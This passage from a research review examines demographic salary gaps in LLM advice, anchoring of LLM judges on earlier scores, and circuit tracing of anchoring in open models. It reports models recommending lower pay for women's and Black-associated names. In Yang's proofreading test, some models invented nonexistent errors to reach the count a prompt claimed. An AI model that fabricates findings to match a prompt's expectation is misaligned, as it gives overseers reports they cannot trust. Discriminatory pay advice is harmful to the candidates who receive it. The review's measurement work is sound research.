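*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 320 first names and 28 occupations, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. When the prompt gave only a name and an occupation, male and female names got significantly different salaries in four occupations with GPT-3.5 and in 12 with Llama 3. Women's names got the higher salary in three of the four occupations with GPT-3.5, but in only one of the 12 with Llama 3. For surgeons, Llama 3 recommended the lowest salaries for Black women's names, at 10% below the average, and the highest for white men's names, at 13% above it.

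They then added biographies without gendered wording and compared different names on the same biography, so the qualifications were identical. The average size of the significant gaps fell from 3.75% to 1.17% in Llama 3 and from 1.13% to 0.73% in GPT-3.5, but significant gaps appeared in more occupations, almost always in favour of men. This test had 20 times as many answers per occupation and could detect much smaller gaps, so the increase doesn't mean the biographies spread the bias.

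The direction of a gap can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from the same period, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Most models rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but offered them less pay. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions on pay. Across industries, the pay gaps were under three cents on the dollar. Neither asking for reasons nor telling the model to be fair reliably reduced bias. However, the paper's bias measure is based on one minus a p-value, which reflects how strong the evidence is that two distributions differ, not how far apart they are. With enough answers, a one-cent gap and a ten-cent gap would both score close to 1.

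Pay gaps also appear in much newer models. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to recommend a salary target for a job candidate, with 20,000 queries per model. Candidates differed in their first names, all stereotypically white, and matching pronouns. Every model recommended more for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The pooled gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues advise against relying on it because it depends on how much weight each model gets. In a separate experiment, where candidates stated their gender outright, the recommendations were $2,408 higher for men.

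Not every study finds a significant effect of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects comparable to those of the names. These results don't contradict a gap in dollar amounts, since a model can rate two people equally and still recommend different salaries for them.

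Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, got a different result by having the models generate the people as well. Four models produced over 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, gender, ethnicity and salary. The models ranked occupations by pay fairly accurately, correlating at 0.73 to 0.80 with official US data. But they overstated the pay of chief executives, by 132% in GPT-4 and 1,425% in Gemini 2.5.

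According to official data, men earned a median of $7,592 more than women in the occupations with enough data. The median gap in the generated data was zero for three models and $750 for Gemini. This was not a matched-prompt test, because the models assigned each worker's gender and often gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same one. Only 11 to 24 occupations per model included both men and women. The result suggests that a model can set a salary without regard to gender when it describes a worker, so such descriptions are not a safe way to predict its advice to a real candidate.

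### What the gap leaves unexplained

A name can suggest social class or age as well as race and gender, and a model may respond to any of them. Salinas and colleagues also paired every white-associated first name with "Becker" and every Black-associated one with "Washington", so part of the racial gap could come from those two surnames. Using several surnames, and first names that people rate as similar in class and age, would narrow the possible explanations.

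Stating the group directly avoids some of this ambiguity, but it can change the model's behaviour. Salinas and colleagues note that GPT-4 often refused to answer when the prompt mentioned race. Pronouns are a milder way to indicate gender. In two of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the pay gap was about twice as large with neutral names and gendered pronouns as with gendered names alone.

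The average gap also doesn't explain one person's number well. Born and colleagues report gaps of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen answer for a man will be higher than one for a woman in 54% to 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there is no gap. A woman who gets a low figure therefore can't conclude that her name caused it. She would have to rerun her prompt many times with different names, and even that would measure only the effect of the name, not of her experience or the job.

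The gap also does not show how the name affects the amount. A lower offer for a house could come from an assumption about the neighbourhood, an association between the name and low prices, or a guess about how hard the seller will bargain. GPT-4's remarks about neighbourhoods make the first explanation plausible, but they are self-explanations and need testing. An investigator could state the same neighbourhood for every seller and see whether the gap closes. The prompt would have to leave out any price, because the gap could also close if the model used that price instead of making its own estimate.

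## Anchoring tests on judges and closed models

An anchoring test is a matched-prompt audit in which only a number changes. It also works on closed models, which outsiders can query but whose weights, gradients and often probabilities they can't see.

### The anchoring index

A full test has three versions of each prompt: one with a low anchor, one with a high anchor and one with no anchor. The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, credits to a 1995 paper by Jacowitz and Kahneman:

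Anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the 1974 wheel experiment, the anchoring index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36. An index of 0 means the median did not move, and an index of 1 means it moved as far as the anchor did.

The version without an anchor shows how much each anchor moved the estimate. Suppose the median estimate without a wheel had been 30. The anchor of 10 would then have pulled the estimate down by 5 of a possible 20 points (0.25), and the anchor of 65 would have pulled it up by 15 of a possible 35 (0.43). Owusu and Feldman found such a difference in language models, which were more susceptible to high anchors than to low ones.

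An average index can hide two different kinds of behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median index was 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. A test with 64 general-knowledge questions and 36 questions about invented quantities would have an average index of about 0.36, the same as the human result, although the model would not have behaved like a person on any of them. People are often partly anchored on questions they partly know.

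An index of 0 can also come from answers that never vary. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor, so their index of 0 could hide a shift in the underlying probabilities.

### Judges that see an earlier score

Companies use language models as judges to score other models' output, and the score from one round can remain in the prompt for the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and used GPT-5.2 to produce one competent answer to each. Eight other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

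The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the grading criteria. A second version added that the answer was a revision. The anchored version also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the experimenters drew at random from 0 to just under 4. The answer never changed, so the earlier score carried no information about its quality. The experimenters made 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, prompt version and level of sampling randomness (four settings), or 192,000 calls in total.

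The table compares the anchored version with the plain one.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

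The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling tasks rather than repeated calls, so the intervals reflect how much the effect varies from text to text. The effect varied a lot for Claude, whose interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25. It was also much weaker in code review (−0.05 on average) than in the other three categories (−0.28 to −0.34).

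A small change in score can matter more than a large one if it moves the score across the acceptance threshold. Gemma's average score fell by about a quarter as much as DeepSeek's, but its acceptance rate fell further.

All the earlier scores were below 4, because the design imitates a system in which accepted answers don't come back for another round. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a high anchor, such as an earlier score of 4.9, would raise the new score. The fall in scores also combines the effects of the earlier score, the attempt count and being told that the answer is a revision. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it included the earlier score.

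Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same task to test whether the size of the earlier score matters. GPT-4.1 returns token probabilities, so they could read the probability of each possible first digit. With the plain prompt, "5" had a probability of 0.93. With any earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9, "4" had a probability close to 1. They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which including an earlier score changes the output but the value of that score has little effect.

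But a first digit of "4" covers every score from 4.0 to 4.9, so this probability can't reveal a move from 4.5 to 4.2. Their results for a summarisation task look more like ordinary anchoring. GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. Its average was 4.25 without an earlier score and 3.82 with earlier scores that averaged 2.48, so it moved 24% of the way toward them. The 0.27 and the 24% nearly agree, as they should if the new score is a weighted average of the judge's own assessment and the earlier score, with about a quarter of the weight on the earlier score.

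### When following a number is an error

Whether a quarter is too much depends on how informative the earlier score is. Suppose a judge's own assessment of a text has a typical error of a points, and the earlier score, taken as a measure of the same text, has an independent error of b points. The most accurate combination is

Best estimate = (1 − w) × own assessment + w × earlier score

w = a² / (a² + b²)

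If a judge follows this rule, its anchoring index is w. When both errors are the same size, w is 0.5, and an index of 0.27 would mean that the judge gives the earlier score too little weight. The earlier score is less reliable if the text has changed since. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, for example, w is 0.10, so an index of 0.27 would be too high. If the earlier number comes from a wheel of fortune, b is effectively infinite and w is 0.

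In the judge experiment, someone who knew that the scores were random should have given them a weight of 0, but the prompt presented them as genuine. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the judgments are not independent, which is weaker than claiming that the judge is irrational. Independence still matters for a system that treats the second score as a fresh opinion. Suppose the first score is 2.0 and the judge would otherwise give 4.0. With a weight of 0.27, the second score becomes 3.46, and the average of the two falls from 3.0 to 2.73 because the first score also affects the second. That would be a fault in the system even if the judge had weighed the evidence correctly.

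An asking price is harder to classify because it is a tactic as well as evidence, and nobody can calculate how much weight it deserves without knowing how sellers choose it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models playing sellers to use anchoring in simulated negotiations, and found that anchoring influenced language models much as it influences people.

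The same problem appears when a prompt states an answer. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. One prompt claimed that the passage had two more errors than it did, and another claimed two fewer. Since the claims differed by four errors, dividing the difference in mean reported count between the two prompts by four gives an anchoring index.

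| Model | Change in reported errors | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 | 0.04 |

These indices are far above the human index for the wheel, but the prompts are not comparable. For example, a proofreader whose editor says that a text has exactly six errors has good reason to look for six. Yang notes that the design can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions.

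Some models reached the number of errors claimed in the prompt by reporting errors that were not there. For a passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt claimed six, it repeated that correction and added five unfounded ones, including four for spaces that did not exist. The Gemini models' low anchoring indices are not good evidence that they resist anchoring, because both models reported two or three errors too few under every prompt.

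Yang's main concern is the effect on evaluation. In a separate test on 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised the models' score for matching that number by 0.22 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

### Controls that separate evidence from bias

The simplest control is an anchor that can't be informative. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, includes such anchors alongside plausible ones. According to Jhang, it separates the two kinds across several ways a number can enter a prompt. If a model's answer moves toward a plausible anchor but not an irrelevant one, the movement may be a reasonable use of evidence, but if it moves equally toward both, the anchor's relevance isn't affecting the answer.

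Plausible and irrelevant anchors often differ in wording and size as well as relevance, which can distort the comparison. Jhang avoids differences in size by using identical numbers with two stated sources. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator and the other attributes it to a reliable reference. The questions ask for factual quantities, and the anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Because the quantities vary greatly in size, Jhang calculates the index from logarithms:

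Log anchoring index = ln(estimate with high anchor / estimate with low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

For a true value of 90, the anchors are 135 and 60, a ratio of 2.25. Estimates of 108 and 81 have a ratio of 1.33. The index is the natural log of the estimate ratio divided by the natural log of the anchor ratio, or 0.288 / 0.811 = 0.35.

With anchors from the random generator, the small open model Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95. At that level, the estimate with the high anchor is 2.15 times the estimate with the low one, even though the prompt states that the number is random. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and it was also small for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for a GPT-6.1 model.

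A low index in this test may reflect knowledge more than judgment about sources, since a model that knows the height of a mountain has no reason to use either number. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for the GPT and Gemini configurations because a preliminary check found that they already knew too many of the answers. The nearly complete anchoring of gpt-oss-120B on invented quantities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* is consistent with this explanation, though that paper also suggests that following the anchor may be rational there, since it is the only relevant number available. Combining the two designs would show whether a low index reflects knowledge or judgment. If a prompt asks about an invented quantity and states that the number is random, the warranted index is 0 and the model has no memorised answer to use instead.

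Wording can matter even for numbers inside pictures. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) added numbers from 0 to 10 to images and asked six vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to score the images. The numbers shifted all six models' scores. But when the paper varied the wording around the numbers, Gemma-4-E4B's scores were significantly affected by numbers with a context and not by abstract numbers.

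The most demanding control is to calculate how far the answer should move. Jhang does this with problems about a test result and a base rate, the share of cases that are positive before anyone takes the test. Suppose the test detects 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by 90/10 = 9:

| Base rate | Odds before the test | Odds after a positive result | Correct answer |
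|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 | 79.4% |

In log-odds, the answer should move as far as the base rate does, so the correct slope is 1, while ignoring the base rate would give a slope of 0. When asked directly for one number, the models in Jhang's main experiment had slopes close to 1 and small errors, so they could weight a number correctly when the prompt supplied everything needed for the calculation. No such formula exists for a house price or an essay grade, so the best control available is usually to say that the number came from a random source.

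### Warnings, reasoning and restating the anchor

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither telling earlier GPT models to ignore the number nor having them reason step by step removed the anchoring effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both remedies on GPT-4.1 with the summarisation task, using earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

| Prompt | Score without an earlier score | Score with one | Change | Increase per point of the earlier score |
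|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis made both measures worse. With the warning, the value of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the presence of an earlier score still lowered the result by almost half a point. A test with only a low and a high anchor would have missed this effect, because its index would have been about 0. The warning also raised scores when there was no earlier score to disregard. Comparing only the anchored prompts would have shown an apparent improvement of 0.23, although the gap between anchored and unanchored scores had grown slightly.

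The warning worked better on a classification task. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a commercial compliance system, each with a human label in one of three categories. For 219 messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly, they gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label and presented it as coming from an earlier evaluation.

| Prompt | Accuracy without → with the wrong label | Correct answers that changed to the wrong label |
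|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Disregard earlier labels | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The classifier mislabeled the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. With the warning, the correction rate still fell from 29.7% to 22.5%. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant earlier scores from the prompt where possible, because no instruction worked in every test.

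One might expect more reasoning to reduce anchoring, since psychologists often attribute anchoring in people to quick, intuitive judgment. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on 30 management scenarios, five of which concerned anchoring. The scenarios came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), whose anchoring items ask for an estimate either directly or after a comparison with a given number. The models chose answers from a fixed scale, and Kraishan measured the shift toward the anchor as a share of the scale's length. The average shift was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and all seven models moved toward the anchor. This figure isn't an anchoring index, because it ignores how far away the anchor was.

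Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and measured how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0, 437, 575 and 620 tokens at these limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above 0, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024 limit. Anchoring did not fall reliably as models used more tokens, but the experiment covered a much narrower range of reasoning than the limits allowed. This finding also conflicts with earlier work. As Jhang notes, Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, and so did *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Kraishan compared Claude and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, which rules out other differences between models, but five anchoring items are too few to settle the disagreement.

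Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, by an average of 0.015, or about 9% of the effect. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), but significance is hard to reach with only five items. A two-sided sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.0625 even when all five items change in the same direction. Kraishan also added the instruction only to the anchored prompts, so the reduction could come from a general effect of the instruction on the answers, like the higher scores that the warning produced in GPT-4.1.

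Jhang tried asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. For random anchors, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Changing the answer scale was no more reliable. In probability problems with percentages in the text, four models repeated one of those percentages in 31% of their responses on a scale of 0 to 100, and in under 1% on a scale of 0 to 13. The drop may only have occurred because the larger numbers no longer fitted the scale. Although the models copied less, their average error rose by 6.8 percentage points.

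### What the answers of a closed model can establish

If a model's answers differ reliably between a low and a high anchor, the anchor affected them, but this finding holds only for the tested prompts and the service as it ran at the time. Jhang could not see the system prompts, sampling settings or server changes behind the commercial models, and Kraishan's token counts show that a provider may convert or ignore a setting the user requests.

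The average effect does not show that the anchor caused a particular answer. With the warning, GPT-4.1 labelled 163 of the 219 messages correctly both when it saw the wrong label and when it didn't, so the net effect was zero. But seven correct answers changed to the wrong label, so at least seven other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the label, since a commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt even at its least random setting.

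The same uncertainty remains when the average effect is large. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Suppose that for one essay it fell from 60% to 38%, so that the rejection rate rose from 40% to 62%, and the author wants to know whether the earlier score caused a rejection. If an earlier score never turns a rejection into an acceptance, the probability is

(62 − 40) / 62 = 35%

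If the earlier score can also turn rejections into acceptances, the probability could be as high as 60/62, or 97%. In that case, adding the score would change 60 of every 100 runs from acceptance to rejection and 38 from rejection to acceptance, while 2 would stay rejected. More calls would measure the two rejection rates more precisely, but they would not narrow the 35% to 97% range, because no single run shows the judge's answer both with and without the earlier score.

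## Tracing an anchor through the network

When a model's weights are public, an investigator can run it with and without an anchor, record the intermediate values of both runs, and copy some of them from one run into the other. If copying one component's values removes the anchor's effect, the effect depended on that component. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a fast approximation of this method to search for the route an anchor takes through four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of each that its developers had trained further to follow instructions.

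### Estimates as multiple choice

Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, which would spread an anchor's effect over several tokens. Owusu and colleagues avoided this by turning 100 estimation questions from a collection of anchoring experiments into multiple choice, so that a single letter stands for the whole answer. Each question has nine options: the true value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one question, the true value is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49.

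A sentence about a slot machine introduces the anchor. The matching control prompt has a string of Xs in place of the anchor, with the same token count, so the other words keep their positions and the two runs can be compared step by step. Owusu and colleagues also varied the order of the options, because models can favour particular letters or positions. They used 20 random orders to measure the models' behaviour and four fixed orders to study the network, which gave 400 pairs of prompts for each anchor.

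The quantity they traced is a difference between two logits:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. When m falls by 1, the probability of the correct option relative to that of the anchor falls by a factor of 2.7. Each cell below gives the result for the low anchor, then for the high one. The shift is the change in the answer's expected value, as a percentage of the options' range. The correlation measures how closely the fall in m tracks the shift toward the anchor across questions.

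| Model | Shift in the estimate | Average change in m | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2% / +13.4% | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% / +20.2% | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5% / +4.2% | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% / +2.3% | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

Since the options run from one anchor to the other, adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a rough equivalent of the anchoring index. This sum is about 0.25 and 0.34 for the two Qwen models and 0.08 and 0.09 for the Llama models, compared with 0.36 for people in the wheel experiment.

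### From patching components to scoring connections

All four models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input.

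The standard way to test a component is activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the investigator repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's values with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, the component probably helps produce that answer.

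Testing every component or connection this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the recorded values and one set of gradients:

Estimated effect of a component ≈ (value in anchored run − value in control run) × (rate at which m changes with that value)

For a component with many values, the estimate is the sum of the products. It assumes that m changes at a constant rate. A variant based on Integrated Gradients relaxes this assumption by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

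Scoring components leaves open how they work together, because a component's output can affect everything after it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with two possible arrangements. Component A might affect the answer only through component B, or it might affect the answer directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching A and B as whole components gives the same result in both cases, but patching the connections between them can tell the cases apart. The gradient approximation extends to connections:

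Estimated effect of A → B ≈ (change in A's output) × (rate at which m changes with B's input)

### How much of the shift a circuit recovers

A ranking of connections is only a set of estimates, so Owusu and colleagues tested it by intervening. They ran the control prompt, kept the control values in the highest-ranked part of the network, and replaced all other values with those from the anchored run. The retained part, C, is a candidate circuit. Its faithfulness is

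f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m(N) is the result for the control prompt and m(∅) is the result when every value comes from the anchored run. If m is 3.0 with the control and 1.0 with the anchor, a circuit that keeps m at 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The formula uses averages over all the prompts, so errors on individual questions can cancel out.

They repeated the test on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and calculated the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. An area of 1 would mean that even the smallest circuits achieved full recovery.

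| What the method scores | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.36–0.67 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Connections | 0.84–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |

Random sets of connections scored between 0.25 and 0.33, but a score of 0.25 reflects no real recovery. The calculation draws a straight line between the two largest sizes, 50% and 100% of the network, so a set that recovers nothing at 50% still gets an area of 0.25.

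The area also gives little information about small circuits. A method that recovers nothing with 2% of the connections and everything with 5% would score 0.965, as high as most of the best results in the table. Faithfulness at a fixed size is more informative. With 5% of the connections, the circuits recovered between 41% and 107% of the change in m, although their areas were all above 0.91.

Owusu and colleagues conclude that pathways between components explain anchoring better than isolated "biased" components do. But this advantage is not specific to anchoring. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, when models completed sentences with names, did arithmetic and answered science questions. They attribute it to their measure of circuit size, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections and so rules out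 small circuits of whole components. The anchoring result is a good reason to score connections, but weak evidence about how anchoring in particular works.

The faithfulness test can also miss parts of the mechanism. Suppose an anchor shifts the answer only if its signal arrives by two routes together. Keeping either route at its control values would then remove the whole shift, so a circuit containing only one of them would have a faithfulness of 1. The reverse experiment would help to find the missing route by putting the circuit's anchored values into an otherwise unanchored run and testing whether they produce the shift.

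### Low anchors, high anchors and further training

In each model, the low and high anchors affected nearly the same layers. Owusu and colleagues added up the connection scores by layer, and the correlation between the low-anchor and high-anchor totals was above 0.99 in every model. The Qwen models had more of the total in the middle and late layers, while the Llama models had more in the early layers and little after the midpoint.

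This close match might have little to do with anchoring. Both tests use the same questions and options, and both depend on whatever mechanism selects a letter. Mueller and colleagues found strong evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions first work out the position of the answer, then retrieve its letter. Any change to the prompt that makes another option more attractive might therefore produce a similar profile. Comparing anchors with another change, such as a misleading hint in words, would show how much of the profile is specific to numbers.

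The circuits also share many individual connections. When each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, a model's low-anchor and high-anchor circuits shared 66% to 71% of their connections, compared with about 5% for two random selections. The circuits of an original model and its instruction-tuned version shared 64% to 66%. But circuits with many of the same connections don't necessarily function the same way. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit that included at least 90% of the components in a hand-built circuit for the same task but had a faithfulness of zero.

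Owusu and colleagues therefore tested whether a circuit from one setting worked in another. The table shows faithfulness with 5% of the connections. The last column uses the circuit from the model's other version, so the row for Qwen2.5-7B uses the instruction-tuned model's circuit and vice versa.

| Model and anchor tested | Own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
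|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Values above 1 are also errors, because the circuit moves m past its control value. The area measure misses these errors because it counts every value above 1 as 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from 1 instead when the goal is to explain everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including an undesirable one. By this measure, the average error in the table is 0.18 for a model's own circuits, 0.29 for circuits from the opposite anchor and 0.46 for circuits from the other version.

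These averages support the conclusion that circuits transfer better between anchors than between versions of a model, but the difference comes entirely from the low anchors. For high anchors, the average error is 0.26 with the opposite anchor's circuit and 0.16 with the other version's. The rankings also seem noisy at this size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the high-anchor circuit recovered twice as much of the low anchor's effect as the low-anchor circuit did. This may be because the method scores each connection separately, and Mueller and colleagues note that such scores may not predict the effect of changing many connections at once.

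### Does anchoring happen in the early layers?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* had earlier concluded that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it occurs mainly in the early layers. The experimenters tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Owusu and colleagues also tested, on ten questions that had already shown anchoring. They added random noise to the representations of important tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question, then restored the original values at one token and layer at a time. Restoring the anchor tokens brought the output closer to the original only in layers before the middle ones.

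Owusu and colleagues found similar results for Llama but not for Qwen, so the early-layer pattern doesn't hold for all models. The two methods also measure different things. Once attention heads have copied an anchor token's information to other positions, restoring the original token has little effect, even though the information can still affect the answer through the later layers. The earlier experiment may therefore show where the anchor's information is copied rather than where its influence ends.

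The use of noise adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise. The peak was much weaker when they replaced the subject with another real subject. They suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike any it normally receives, and they recommend replacing tokens instead. The anchoring experiment also measured success by the overall similarity of the output probabilities, which doesn't show whether the estimate moved toward the anchor.

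### Confidence can change the effect without changing the route

Owusu and Feldman's earlier work found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, and that unsure models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The conversion of logits to probabilities could produce part of this pattern even if the anchor takes the same route through the network in both cases. Suppose an anchor raises the logit of its own option by 1, and only one other option is competitive. If the other option leads by 4, the anchor option's probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. If it leads by 0.5, the probability rises from 38% to 62%. The same logit increase therefore changes the probability more when the model is unsure, whether or not the leading option is correct.

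The measure m also has a weakness when a model is confidently wrong, because it always compares the anchor with the correct option. If the model is nearly certain of a wrong answer other than the anchor, the anchor and the correct option both have very low probabilities, and even a large change in m will barely affect the estimate. Analysing confident and uncertain questions separately would show whether the model uses different circuits for them or whether only the initial lead differs.

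### Tracing m is not the same as tracing the estimate

The correlations between m and the shift in the estimate range from 0.18 to 0.75, so some of the circuits explain a quantity that is only weakly related to that shift. The weakest case is the high anchor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There, the anchor lowered m more than four times as much as in the original Llama but shifted the estimate only about half as much, and only 65 of the 100 estimates moved in the expected direction. The circuits for this case score 0.95 on the area measure, which shows that they recover m well but doesn't show that they explain the estimate.

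An example with three of the options for the 27-day question shows how m and the estimate can disagree. The probabilities are invented.

| Option | Control | With the high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 27 days (correct) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 49 days (anchor) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The anchor becomes more likely relative to the correct option, and m falls from 1.10 to 0.47. But the expected value moves away from the anchor, from 29.0 to 28.3 days. Owusu and colleagues name the shift in expected value as an alternative target. It would be easy to use here because each option has a single logit, and circuits based on it would explain the estimate itself.

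Because m includes the anchor's own option, it also can't distinguish an estimate pulled toward 49 from a preference for an option that repeats a number in the prompt. A test could compare the correct option with the one next to the anchor. If the same connections increased the model's preference for that neighbouring option, copying would be a less likely explanation.

The multiple-choice format also limits the findings. The list of options includes both anchors even in the control prompt, and the model cannot answer outside the range of the options. The results also depend on the number of options. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both anchors moved the estimate in the expected direction on 66% of questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two. Owusu and colleagues caution that models may express anchoring differently when they write free numbers or reason before answering.

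### What the network adds to the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo divided an answer's log-probability among the fields of a prompt and did not attempt to explain the network. In a circuit analysis, researchers start from a known difference between two prompts and look for the parts of the network that transmit it. The analysis therefore provides no new evidence that the anchor affected the answer, or by how much. But it can distinguish between models that behave alike but work differently, which attribution to the prompt can't do.

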